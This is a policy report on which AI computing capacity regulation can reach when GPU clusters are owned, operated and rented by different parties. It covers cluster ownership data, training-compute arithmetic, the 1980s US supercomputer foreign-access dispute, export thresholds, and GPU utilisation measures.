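# Which computing capacity AI rules can reach when clusters are owned by one party, rented by another and put to new uses

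## Owners, operators and users of a GPU cluster, and how its capacity is measured

A GPU cluster is a set of graphics processing units, or other chips designed for AI, connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. AI developers use clusters to train models and then to run them for customers. The most capable models need tens of thousands of chips or more, and clusters of that size are expensive and hard to hide. Governments have therefore tried to regulate AI partly through its hardware, for instance by restricting chip exports or requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

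Any rule on computing capacity has to specify who or what it applies to. If a law places duties on the owner of a large cluster, it applies to the developer when the owner trains its own models there. If the owner rents the cluster to another company, the law still applies to the owner, which may know little about its customer's work, and places no duty on the company training the model. The more often owners and users are different companies, the more this matters, and at the largest sites they usually are different.

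### Who does what at a cluster

The owner holds title to the chips. The operator keeps them powered and cooled and assigns jobs to machines. The tenant rents chips for its own work, such as training a model. The tenant may also serve end users, such as people typing questions into a chatbot running on the rented chips. One company can fill several of these roles. "Provider" here means any company that gives others access to chips, whether or not it owns them.

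Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, keeps a database of data centres in which the chip owner is "not necessarily the owner or operator of the facility". The table shows the five sites that Epoch AI ranked as the largest in the world by computing power in late November 2026, along with the users it lists for each. Capacity is given in H100-equivalents, a unit based on one widely used Nvidia chip.

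| Site | Chip owner | Users | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 |

Only Prometheus has the simplest arrangement, in which the owner is also the sole user. The hyperscale clouds, the very large general-purpose services of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, divide their chips between customers and in-house work, sometimes at a single site. Specialised GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", concentrate on renting out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, has about 850 megawatts of active data centre capacity, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership, and there are dozens of smaller ones.

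In colocation, the chip owner puts its machines in somebody else's building and pays for space, power and cooling, so a regulator who looked up the owner of the land would not find the owner of the chips. Oracle does something similar on a very large scale by leasing its data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership estimates notes that Oracle has told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment.

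A tenant can also take a whole site. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, but by most reports built the campus for Anthropic, which is probably its only large user. A middleman can rent capacity and resell it, as Microsoft does with some of the capacity it rents from neoclouds. At the Helios site, CoreWeave owns the chips and Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user. If Microsoft rents those chips to its own customer, CoreWeave can check Microsoft thoroughly without learning who is training a model on the chips.

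The tenant is not always easy to identify. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models from their own data centres. Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue, so it looks like a tenant. Before 2026 Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models in much the same way, but OpenAI paid nothing for the computing and booked only a fifth of the revenue. The machines did the same sort of work in both cases. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out both contracts and reports that estimates of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing capacity can change by around 10 to 25% depending on whether such capacity is counted as the developer's own.

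Outside investors or building developers share ownership of some data centres through joint ventures or special purpose vehicles (companies set up to hold a single project). Meta's planned Hyperion site is to be owned this way.

These arrangements can change. An owner with spare chips may rent them to a competitor and still own them, as SpaceX did with its Colossus 1 site in May 2026. Outsiders have trouble tracking such changes. Epoch AI has named a chip owner at 86 of the 96 sites in its database, but users at only 71. Its table of the largest sites also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 on every date back to August 2024, long before Anthropic rented it. This is a minor flaw in how a research group presents its data, but an official register with a single field for the current user would have a more serious problem, because each update would erase the record of who was using the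 machines when an earlier model was trained.

### Where a rule can attach

A rule can apply at five points, and the authority needs different information for each. To regulate chips, it must track each sale and shipment and, for the rule to keep working, know where each chip is now. To regulate a site or cluster, it must know how many chips are there and how they are networked. To regulate providers, it must know which companies sell access to chips and whether they carry out the checks the law requires. To regulate customers, it must know who the tenant is and often who its ultimate parent is, meaning the company at the top of its chain of ownership. The provider usually collects this information in a know-your-customer check. To regulate a training run, it must know the total number of operations that went into the model, across all the machines the developer used.

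A data centre site is not necessarily a single cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 kilometres) and share a hardware owner or facility operator, but the buildings may not share a network. A satellite image can therefore show that a site is large, but not that its chips can work together on one model.

Providers are attractive targets for rules because they already hold much of the relevant information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do in controlling money laundering. Providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers report and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. At a minimum, a provider has billing information and basic technical data on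 how its hardware is running. According to the paper, the provider could probably use these to tell large-scale training from other work and estimate how much computing a job consumed. It would need access to the customer's code and data to establish what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

Much of this depends on the provider and the developer being separate companies. Heim and colleagues anticipated this and wanted the duties to cover companies that supply computing power to themselves, so that a developer could not escape them by classing its use as internal. That closes the legal gap but does not replace the second source of information, because the company is reporting on its own training runs, and the scheme was meant to supplement such self-reporting. When capacity is resold, there are instead two or more providers, and the one that owns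 the machines may not know the final customer.

### From capacity to training compute

Capacity is the maximum number of operations per second that a set of chips can perform. It does not depend on what the chips are used for, but it does depend on the number format, since chips process short numbers faster than long ones. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on 16-bit numbers.

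US export rules account for bit length by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. For 8-bit operations on the H100, that gives 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The 16-bit result is nearly the same because the chip performs about half as many operations per second at that length.

Analysts tend to prefer H100-equivalents for measuring mixed fleets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates them by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million. The roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon had at New Carlisle at the end of 2025 counted as only about 470,000. A threshold based on the number of chips would treat these two fleets as much closer in size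 than they are in performance. The peak speeds come from manufacturers' specifications, though, and real performance can fall well short of them.

Training compute is the total number of operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer spends on training a model. To get from capacity to training compute one needs two more quantities, time and utilisation. Utilisation is the share of capacity that does useful work. It differs from allocation, the share that somebody has booked: a tenant may book every chip in a cluster and still reach a utilisation of only 40%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The conversion is

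training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each performing about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, has a combined capacity of about 10^19 operations per second. Utilisation varies between runs, but 40% is a round figure for illustration. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster would then perform 10^19 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

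Whether that counts as a large training run depends on the threshold, and lawmakers have used both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. It also depends on how the tenants divide the cluster and for how long. All the rows below describe the same 10,000 chips at the same utilisation.

| Use of the cluster | Training compute per model (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for 28 days | 9.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
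| One model for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| One model for 300 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, barely |
| Four tenants, 2,500 chips and one model each, for 90 days | 7.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

A rule based on the cluster treats every row alike because the capacity is the same in each. A rule based on the training run distinguishes between them, but someone then has to add up the operations for each model. That count is difficult when one developer uses several providers. A tenant could train for three weeks on one rented cluster of this size, save the half-trained model and continue for three weeks on another. Each provider would record about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the lower threshold, but training the finished model would have taken about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

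The provider's bill gives only a rough estimate of the total computation. It would show 21.6 million chip-hours for the 90-day run. At full utilisation and 16-bit precision, that is at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would seem to rule out a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the tenant trained with 8-bit numbers, the ceiling would double to about 1.5 × 10^26, and the bill alone could no longer rule out such a model. In practice, utilisation is far enough below 100% that the actual total would be well below the ceiling. Still, a provider that wanted to certify that a customer had stayed under a threshold would need measurements from the hardware as well as the invoice.

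At the largest sites, the length of a rental hardly limits what a tenant could train, and the number of chips the tenant gets matters much more. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 would pass 10^26 FLOP in about two days if all its chips worked on one model. However, several users share the site, and it may not be possible to use every chip for a single job.

### Who owns the chips, and how much of the capacity others rent

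Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world's total and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chip makers had by then sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Perhaps 16 million were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six.

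These figures are uncertain because Epoch AI builds them from chip makers' revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports, and lacks a full breakdown of the smaller owners. They are also a year old, in a market where the capacity sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that one supplier's shipments of Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of all the capacity sold up to the end of 2025. The five companies' share may have risen or fallen since the figures were compiled. Nvidia reported that customers outside this group led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, while Google's in-house chips have added to the group's share.

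A rule on ownership would be easy to administer because there are so few owners, but it would miss some of the most important developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* "tracks ownership, not usage" and credits rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely figure in it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates the capacity available to five leading labs at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the most, with about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million and Anthropic with 1.19 million. The estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have been first. DeepMind's parent company owns the chips DeepMind uses, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs.

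There is no comparable world figure for how much capacity owners rent to others. Epoch AI calls the relative size of the hyperscalers' three main uses (cloud rental, in-house labs, and products such as advertising systems) "quite unclear". The best evidence from an owner comes from Google's finance chief, who said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business in 2025. That share overstates rental, because the cloud business also runs Google's own Gemini models for corporate customers.

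OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for some 15 to 20% of the world's running AI capacity at the end of 2025, so owners must have been renting out at least roughly that share. Neocloud customers and the many smaller tenants of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle add to this lower bound. Adding Google's half as well would count the chips Anthropic rents from Google twice.

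## Shared supercomputers: the 1985 dispute over foreign users, and what followed

Before GPU clusters existed, the US government had to decide who could use supercomputers that belonged to others. Sanger (1985), in *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers*, reported that a supercomputer cost more than $10 million and that fewer than 150 existed worldwide. Most private owners kept their machines for their own work, but a few sold time to outsiders. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds academic research, was about to pay for several more that thousands of scientists would share. US export rules kept supercomputers out of the Soviet Union, but nothing stopped a Soviet scientist visiting an American university from using one there.

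### The agreement with Japan

Only the United States and Japan made supercomputers at the time. An American export ban would have achieved little if Soviet scientists could use Japanese machines, or American machines in third countries. In March 1984 an interagency group in Washington therefore decided to seek an agreement with Japan, and Japan accepted. Each foreign sale would carry a "no access" condition for nationals of countries proscribed by CoCom, the Western allies' export control committee. These included the Soviet bloc and China. This account comes from the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of formerly secret papers from that August. West Germany was also part of the arrangement, whose existence was classified.

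The condition still applied after the sale, so a buyer in an allied country could own a supercomputer and have no right to let a visiting Soviet scientist run a program on it. Some allies disliked the consequences. In May 1986, according to Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament, Paddy Ashdown asked about a new regulation on the use of American-made supercomputers in Britain, and whether the government would ban all contact between British academics who used university supercomputers and their colleagues in 19 countries under US embargo. The minister, Chris Patten, said it would not.

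The United States had no such rule at home. US negotiators had to explain this gap during the talks with Japan, and said the matter was under review. By August 1985 William Schneider, the State Department official who chaired the interagency group, was telling colleagues that Japan had already refused three dozen visa applications to comply with the agreement. He said the US had to design a domestic "functional equivalent" if it wanted to preserve the agreement.

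The working group under Schneider had three aims: to keep proscribed countries from acquiring a supercomputer, learning how to make one, or using one for military or intelligence work that a less powerful machine could not do. Controls on sales serve the first aim, and controls on manufacturing technology serve the second. The third requires some control over users, wherever the machine is and whoever owns it. The group noted that scientists from proscribed countries had already used US supercomputers for hundreds of hours, which some officials thought was more than enough for significant military work. The papers cite no case of anyone doing such work.

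### Sorting the machines by owner

The working group counted 109 US-made supercomputers worldwide, excluding the Defense Department's. Of these, 65 were in the United States: 29 at government installations, six at universities and 30 in the private sector. Most private owners kept their machines for their own use, but two of the private machines were available by the hour to any customer.

The group divided the domestic machines into two categories. Category I covered machines that government agencies owned and operated, for which the group considered a strict "no access" rule. Category II covered all the others, including university machines, for which it drew up several options. Starting with Category I was attractive because the government could give orders about its own property, and doing so was the minimum needed to show Japan and West Germany that it was serious. But a rule confined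 to Category I would have covered only 29 of the 65 machines, and neither of the two that anyone could rent.

When the agencies met on 12 August 1985, all but two supported this first step, the rule for government machines. The Energy Department, which had helped negotiate the agreement with Japan, and the White House science office said that nobody had briefed them on the threat and that the factual case for restricting access was weak. Schneider left the question open until officials from both agencies had visited the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

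Some government-owned machines had outside users. NASA opened its new Cray-2 to more than 150 scientists around the country in July 1986, including some at universities, and planned to double that number, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Gives Scientists Use of Supercomputer*. They connected by satellite. Digital Productions, a Hollywood company, leased out its Cray X-MP when it was not producing graphics for films and television commercials. A list of owners would have shown only a private machine, although its users changed from job to job. Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*, from December 1985, mentions Digital Productions and Boeing Computing Services among the companies whose machines academics could use. An NSF lawyer had named a third firm, United Computing, as a commercial seller of computer time. The official count of two rentable machines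 may therefore have been too low, unless some of these companies were more selective about customers than the wording suggests.

The hardest machines to classify were those planned for four new centres that NSF was funding at Princeton, Cornell, the University of Illinois and the University of California, San Diego. Government funding was a reason to treat them like the government's own machines, but universities would run them. The working group recommended Category II so that universities would not have to apply one set of rules to an NSF-funded computer and another to a computer they had bought themselves. NSF and the other agencies agreed. But this put the largest planned expansion of shared computing in the category for which the government had no agreed policy.

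### Three ways to treat foreign users

The working group set out three options for Category II, with arguments on each side. They are condensed below from the State Department papers.

| Option | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| No access, enforced by refusing visas or attaching conditions to them | Matches the terms of foreign sales and Japan's practice; gives the most protection; leaves enforcement to the government; affects few people | Ends harmless joint research; may bring retaliation against US scientists abroad; offends some academics; requires more monitoring by the FBI and the immigration service; may not be fully effective |
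| No access, with exceptions that the government grants case by case | Allows some exceptions that academics want | Weakens the regime abroad; strains the government and annoys universities and companies; leaves computer centres with much of the paperwork and enforcement |
| Indirect access for defined cases, with centre managers screening and monitoring the work | Lets basic research continue; reveals what the programs do; some academics may accept it more readily | Needs a complicated bureaucracy; makes diversion more likely; burdens managers; is hard to enforce against remote users; makes full restrictions on foreign sales impossible to sustain |

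Visa control doesn't require anyone to understand the computing, because an official needs to know only a person's nationality and destination. Under the third option, monitored access, somebody has to read a program and judge whether it is harmless, and the working group expected computer centre managers to be uncomfortable in that role. But monitored access is the only option that shows what a foreign scientist is doing with the machine. The working group gave monitoring a good deal of weight when it assessed the threat, because it thought foreign users were unlikely to do illicit military work if they believed someone was watching. The strongest argument against monitored access was diplomatic, because the US could hardly insist that buyers abroad exclude people whom its own universities admitted. The agencies chose "no access" as the opening position for talks with universities.

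Visas also don't restrict people who connect from abroad. In 1986 a senior Soviet official said that Soviet researchers were using data networks in Canada, Europe and elsewhere to reach American databases (Schrage, 1986, *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access of Soviets to Computer Data*). They were retrieving information rather than using a supercomputer, but the same kind of connection could in principle carry computing jobs. The working group was aware that remote access would make enforcement harder, and that commercial time-sharing companies knew their customers less well than university centres did.

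As a first step, the group proposed voluntary safeguards for all centres outside the government: briefings, passwords, and physical security for the computer and its terminals, including remote ones. NSF accepted everything except the measures for remote terminals, saying there were too many terminals to make securing each one practicable. It suggested improving security on the front-end computers, the smaller machines through which users' jobs reached the supercomputer. Checks would then take place at a point the operator controlled instead of at every terminal, much as current proposals for cloud regulation rely on the provider. The other agencies asked the working group to reconsider the terminals. A password check at the front end can identify the account sending a job, but not the person using it.

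### The universities refuse to sign

NSF knew that other agencies were working on a policy on foreign users. Before there was one, it put a clause in its contracts with the four universities to bar citizens of Warsaw Pact countries and China from the new machines. University officials discovered the clause when they received the contracts, and they refused to sign. Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*, from September 1985, quotes the Princeton centre's acting financial director, Allen Sinisgalli: "It took us all by surprise." He objected mainly that the government was imposing controls on a facility that would do no classified work.

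San Diego was the exception, in that it accepted wording the Defense Department had suggested. Sanger reports that a private company that was to operate the machine for the university had negotiated the contract. A computer's operator may have different views from its owner about who should use it.

NSF then backed down and replaced the ban with a clause committing each centre to follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted. San Diego and the Princeton consortium accepted this, although Princeton reserved the right to withdraw. Illinois and Cornell objected even to the new clause, and according to Physics Today NSF dropped it for them. According to the magazine's December article, however, every contract contained a reminder that national policy would apply. NSF's lawyers believed that a policy signed by the president would bind the centres whatever the contracts said.

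The Pentagon based its case on consistency. Stephen Bryen, who ran its export control work, said that a country that refuses to sell a computer but lets the same buyers use it inside the country's own borders has lost "the whole export-control battle in one swoop". In 1986 he went further, saying the government presumed that access to a supercomputer was the same as exporting it. BIS departed from that position in its 2009 opinion on cloud computing. *Curb on Campus Computers* (Sanger, 1985) reports an example from Bryen's colleague Donald Goldstein. Soviet scientists had asked American colleagues for computer time to model the effects of a nuclear war on the atmosphere, and Goldstein saw an "obvious spillover" between such a study and calculations about a nuclear explosion on an American target.

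Academics doubted that the risk was real. They said that supercomputer time was scarce and that a Soviet scientist would be foolish to run secret military calculations on an American machine. They also refused to police their guests. Stanford had already refused in 1982, when the State Department asked it to enforce restrictions on a visiting Soviet robotics expert. Stanford cancelled his visit, arguing that the government could not let a man into the country and then expect a university to follow him around. *Big Brother Wins Another*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from February 1986, argued that a government worried about a particular scholar should refuse the visa. It also noted that private owners remained free to sell supercomputer time to anyone.

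The American Physical Society (APS) was the first professional body to take a public position. In November 1985 its council accepted that the government could classify information essential to national defence, but called restrictions on unclassified university facilities "an unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom". Howard Greyber, a Defense Department physicist writing as an ordinary APS member, replied in Physics Today's *Supercomputer access* (1986) that universities received tax exemptions and large public subsidies and owed something in return. Robert Park, answering for the society, argued that if access counted as export, the same reasoning would apply to hundreds of items of campus equipment that American companies could not ship to proscribed countries.

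Park's objection is harder to answer than the general appeal to academic freedom, because Bryen's presumption contains no test for distinguishing supercomputers from other controlled equipment. One could add a test, such as whether the user can carry away results of direct military value, but the government would then have to look at what each user was computing, which a ban by nationality avoids.

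Nobody knew how many people the ban would affect. John Connolly, who ran NSF's supercomputing office, checked the names of 700 principal investigators against State Department records and found two Czech citizens. He thought it senseless to endanger a valuable programme for what was "at most" a 1% problem. But the working group had listed the small number of people affected as an argument for a ban. Connolly's check covered only the leaders of research projects, so it would have missed the students and visiting scholars who were the Pentagon's main worry.

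The State Department and the critics agreed that any controls on campus supercomputers should also cover commercial ones. Pamela Smith, an aide to Schneider, told Physics Today that controlling only the campus machines "just wouldn't make sense", and an NSF lawyer called commercial time-leasing a loophole that any policy would need to close. He also said that if a university bought a supercomputer without government money, Washington could do little about its users beyond denying or limiting visas.

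### What the government finally adopted

The administration does not appear to have adopted a general rule on foreign users, although for a while it seemed to have done so. The Los Angeles Times editorial of February 1986 said that the government had "apparently won", and in May Schrage reported a recent Pentagon ruling that Soviet scientists should not use supercomputers in the United States. That month, however, Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, publicly doubted the need for a ban without exceptions.

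In early 1987 officials were still arguing about whether the government had any authority over the university machines. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, had issued a broad policy on sensitive information in computer systems in October 1986. Pentagon officials said that it covered all agencies, including NSF. NSF officials replied that their agency had no control over the supercomputers or their output because it had turned over ownership. Physics Today's *Making waves*, from January 1987, reports this exchange and adds that another interagency panel was studying the question. NSF had been able to set conditions in 1985 because it was paying for the machines. After it gave up both the conditions and ownership, it could plausibly say that the machines were someone else's responsibility.

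The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Coalition Building Pays Off*, from 1988, reports that NSF had sent the administration its draft guidelines, which would allow foreign scientists to use American supercomputers. In February 1989 a State Department official still could not say whether Soviet researchers would be able to use a planned national supercomputer network. "We need to look at the implications," he told the Los Angeles Times for *Open Exchange of Information vs. Security Concerns*.

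### Export thresholds and clusters of ordinary machines

Controls on supercomputers abroad continued and for a time became more detailed. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* describes a plan that the US and Japan announced in June 1991. Security staff would constantly monitor certain exported machines, and inspectors would examine programs and audit what the computers did. The plan would also limit who could use a machine and what types of programs they could run. The two governments agreed to consult each other before exports to certain countries, including ones outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. These conditions amounted to regulating the owner, the user and the use at once. They were feasible because there were few supercomputers and each sale was a major event.

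Officials used a performance threshold to decide which sales needed this treatment, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS measured capacity, as the chip ratings in today's export rules do.

Computers soon outgrew the thresholds used to define supercomputers. In 1985 a supercomputer was a machine that performed more than 100 million floating-point operations per second. One H100 performs about ten million times as many, although on lower-precision numbers. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) concluded that progress in both high-performance and mainstream computing had made fixed thresholds obsolete, and discussed indexing performance levels instead. The Clinton administration raised the supercomputer threshold from 195 MTOPS to 2,000 in September 1993, and within about two years it was preparing to raise the limits again.

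Seymour Goodman, a computer scientist who specialised in these controls, worked on the question with several groups of colleagues. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a chapter in a National Research Council volume, covered both the problem of controllability and the prospects for cooperation with Russia. One of the Russian co-authors headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory of the kind the controls were meant to keep from using American machines.

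The study with the most influence on policy, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), came a year later. It tested the premises of the whole system and concluded that the US could not effectively control exports of some computers. It argued that a threshold has to be high enough that the machines above it are few and traceable, or the government cannot enforce it, but low enough to catch the machines that matter for national security. According to a summary in GAO (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the study found important military applications at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 and above. Controls below 7,000 would be too expensive and increasingly ineffective, and would burden the computer industry and damage the credibility of export controls in general.

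Those figures still left room for a threshold of around 7,000 MTOPS. But the lower limit rises as ordinary computers improve, while a weapons calculation that needed 7,000 MTOPS in 1995 needs no more in later years. Eventually, machines capable of the work become too common to control. Raising the threshold then keeps the rule enforceable, but it no longer covers the applications that justified it.

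Clustering made the enforceable limit rise faster. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defines a high-performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of "easily available" workstations or personal computers. Suppose the threshold is 2,000 MTOPS and a workstation is rated at 250. Nobody needs a licence to export one workstation, or to export eight to eight different addresses. Once linked, the eight have a theoretical capacity of 2,000 MTOPS. Export officials see individual sales, but the buyer creates the supercomputer after the last sale by connecting the machines.

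Eight linked workstations can do as much as one large computer if the work divides into independent parts. If the parts must constantly exchange results, slow connections waste much of the theoretical capacity. A cluster with a poor network was an inferior substitute for a supercomputer, but the gap narrowed as networks got faster. AI clusters are the fully developed form of the same idea. The question of when separate machines count as one has returned on a larger scale, with BIS having to decide in its remote access rule of November 2026 how to treat linked sites.

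President Clinton announced a broad relaxation of controls on computer exports in October 1995. According to Goodman's former department, *Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the new policy and for a renegotiated agreement with Japan. The policy removed controls on exports to North America, most of Europe and parts of Asia, and loosened them for most other countries. At a hearing on the change, the chairman of a U.S. Senate subcommittee noted that individual licences for supercomputer exports had fallen by almost 90%.

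Fewer licences also meant fewer conditions on users, such as the monitoring and access limits of 1991, because an exporter who needs no licence has no licence conditions to pass on to the buyer. After the controls were relaxed, Congress learned that nuclear weapons complexes in Russia and China had obtained American supercomputers, and in 1997 it gave the government a larger role in deciding who could buy them. Lawmakers had to add a separate check on the end user because a performance threshold does not depend on who the buyer is.

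In 1998 Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* examined whether the premises of export control still held. One premise was that some problems important to national security could be solved only in severely degraded form without high-performance computers. Another was that countries of concern had the scientific and military means to pursue those problems. A third was that high-performance computers had features that allowed effective control. Clustering mainly affects the third, because ordinary workstations have few features that set them apart. When the Commerce Department released the study, it highlighted the finding that the technology was evolving "at an astounding rate".

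### Peer-reviewed computing time and the dispute of 2026

While export officials adjusted thresholds, the public computing centres had their own way of deciding who could use a machine. Academic users usually do not pay for computing time. They submit a project proposal, other scientists judge its merit, and the centre allots time to successful applicants. The system exists to ration a scarce resource, but in September 1985 Erich Bloch, the director of NSF, argued in a letter to Schneider that it also protected against misuse.

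Most computing time at the new centres was to go to peer-reviewed research. Users would be told which project their time was for and that no other use was authorised. The centres would give NSF lists of all users, which intelligence agencies could see. They would also record each user's time to the millisecond and report it to NSF and the project leader. Bloch thought that anyone who used more time than the work seemed to need would "quickly attract attention". He considered break-ins a minor threat and abuse of authorised access a larger one. Physics Today describes the letter at length.

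These measures suited the working group's view that foreign users would avoid military work if they expected someone to notice it. They would also give NSF more information about its users than a commercial seller of computer time normally had about its customers, since research proposals include the purpose of the work and bills list only the time used. But the measures left gaps. Bloch's plan allowed small blocks of industrial use without any review. It also let students from the Soviet bloc do short calculations under faculty supervision, on the theory that this added no risk beyond admitting them to study. Scientific reviewers look for good science, so Goldstein's example of a model of the atmosphere after a nuclear war might have passed review easily. A log of computing time would have shown nothing unusual either, because the user would have been doing exactly what the proposal described.

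The dispute over access has since revived, with China replacing the Soviet Union. Researchers now apply for time on many NSF-funded supercomputers through a programme called ACCESS. In January 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, urged NSF to audit the programme immediately. FDD (2026) also proposes expelling all academics affiliated with an adversary's military or with any institution under trade sanctions, and calls for stricter research security at NSF and other federal grant-making agencies.

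FDD concedes that the extent of Chinese universities' access to American supercomputers "remains unclear". This weakens the case for expulsions more than the case for an audit, which could measure the problem first. NSF is probably better placed than a commercial provider to conduct one, because applications for research time name the project and the people responsible for it. Collaborators who join later, or who have more than one affiliation, would be harder to trace.

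The proposed test is also narrower than the one in the 1985 contracts. NSF's original clause excluded people by citizenship, so it would have barred a Chinese student at Cornell with no military connection. FDD's test is based on the user's institution, so it would allow that student but exclude a scientist of any nationality who worked for a sanctioned university. This partly answers the old objection about academic freedom, but the programme would have to track sanctions lists and users' employers, both of which change. An audit of ACCESS would not cover computing time that the same institutions buy from commercial providers, which is the gap NSF's lawyer identified in 1985.

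## Idle GPUs in China and the economics of renting them out

Public supercomputing centres allot time by judging research proposals, whereas a company with spare GPUs mostly considers what somebody would pay for them. Most owners have spare chips at some point, because a training run ends before the next one is ready or a product attracts fewer users than planned. The owner has already paid for the chips and can either leave them idle or rent them out. If it rents them out, a cluster built for its own research becomes a commercial service, even though no chips have been sold or moved.

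China has the best-documented surplus of AI computing capacity. Local governments and companies new to the industry built hundreds of AI computing centres there, many of which are partly idle. Since 2025, the state has been setting up a national network to sell their unused capacity.

### Booked, active and productive chips

How much capacity counts as spare depends on how one measures use. Allocation is the easiest measure because the owner can read it from the booking system. Chip activity is harder to interpret. Standard monitoring tools report the share of time a GPU is running some program, usually called "GPU utilization". *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that this measures time, not useful computation. A GPU that is only waiting for data can still count as active.

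Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the measure that belongs in the formula for training compute. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines it as

MFU = operations per second achieved on the model's computation ÷ peak operations per second of all the chips × 100.

Suppose tenants have booked 950 chips in a cluster of 1,000. Of these, 475 are training a model, and they are active all the time and reach 40% of their peak speed. The other 475 run chatbots with few users, and they are active half the time and reach only 2% of peak speed.

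| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | 950 ÷ 1,000 | 95% |
| Chip activity | (475 × 100% + 475 × 50%) ÷ 1,000 | 71% |
| FLOP utilisation | (475 × 40% + 475 × 2%) ÷ 1,000 | 20% |

This cluster is almost full, with only 50 chips left for a new customer to rent, yet four-fifths of its capacity goes unused. To free more chips, the owner would have to solve the software problem of making the chatbots share them.

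Calculating MFU normally requires facts about the model, such as its number of parameters and layers, which a provider may not have. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes how to estimate FLOP utilisation for any job without these facts or any changes to the customer's software. The method combines the chip's clock speed with data from a counter on each Nvidia chip that records how busy its matrix-multiplication units are. The estimate is less accurate for some workloads than for others, but a provider with this data could still put a much tighter bound on a customer's training compute than it could from the bill, without seeing the customer's code.

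### Measurements from shared clusters

Published measurements of GPU use vary widely. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) lists estimates of about 5%, 5 to 30%, 25 to 50% and "below 50%" from earlier reports and papers, and adds that a higher allocation rate does not necessarily mean the jobs produce more effective output.

The detailed evidence comes mainly from research clusters. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports fine-grained monitoring of a cluster where each job keeps its GPU to itself until it releases it. In half of the jobs, the GPU's processing units were active less than 5% of the time on average, and over 70% of jobs used less than a fifth of the GPU's memory. These are shares of jobs rather than chip-hours, so many short experiments can dominate the count even when a few long training runs take up most of the machine. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle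 in GPU Clusters* (2026) studied a related state, in which a job occupies a GPU and draws power but does little computing. Its data also come from an academic cluster, and the paper warns against applying the totals to industry.

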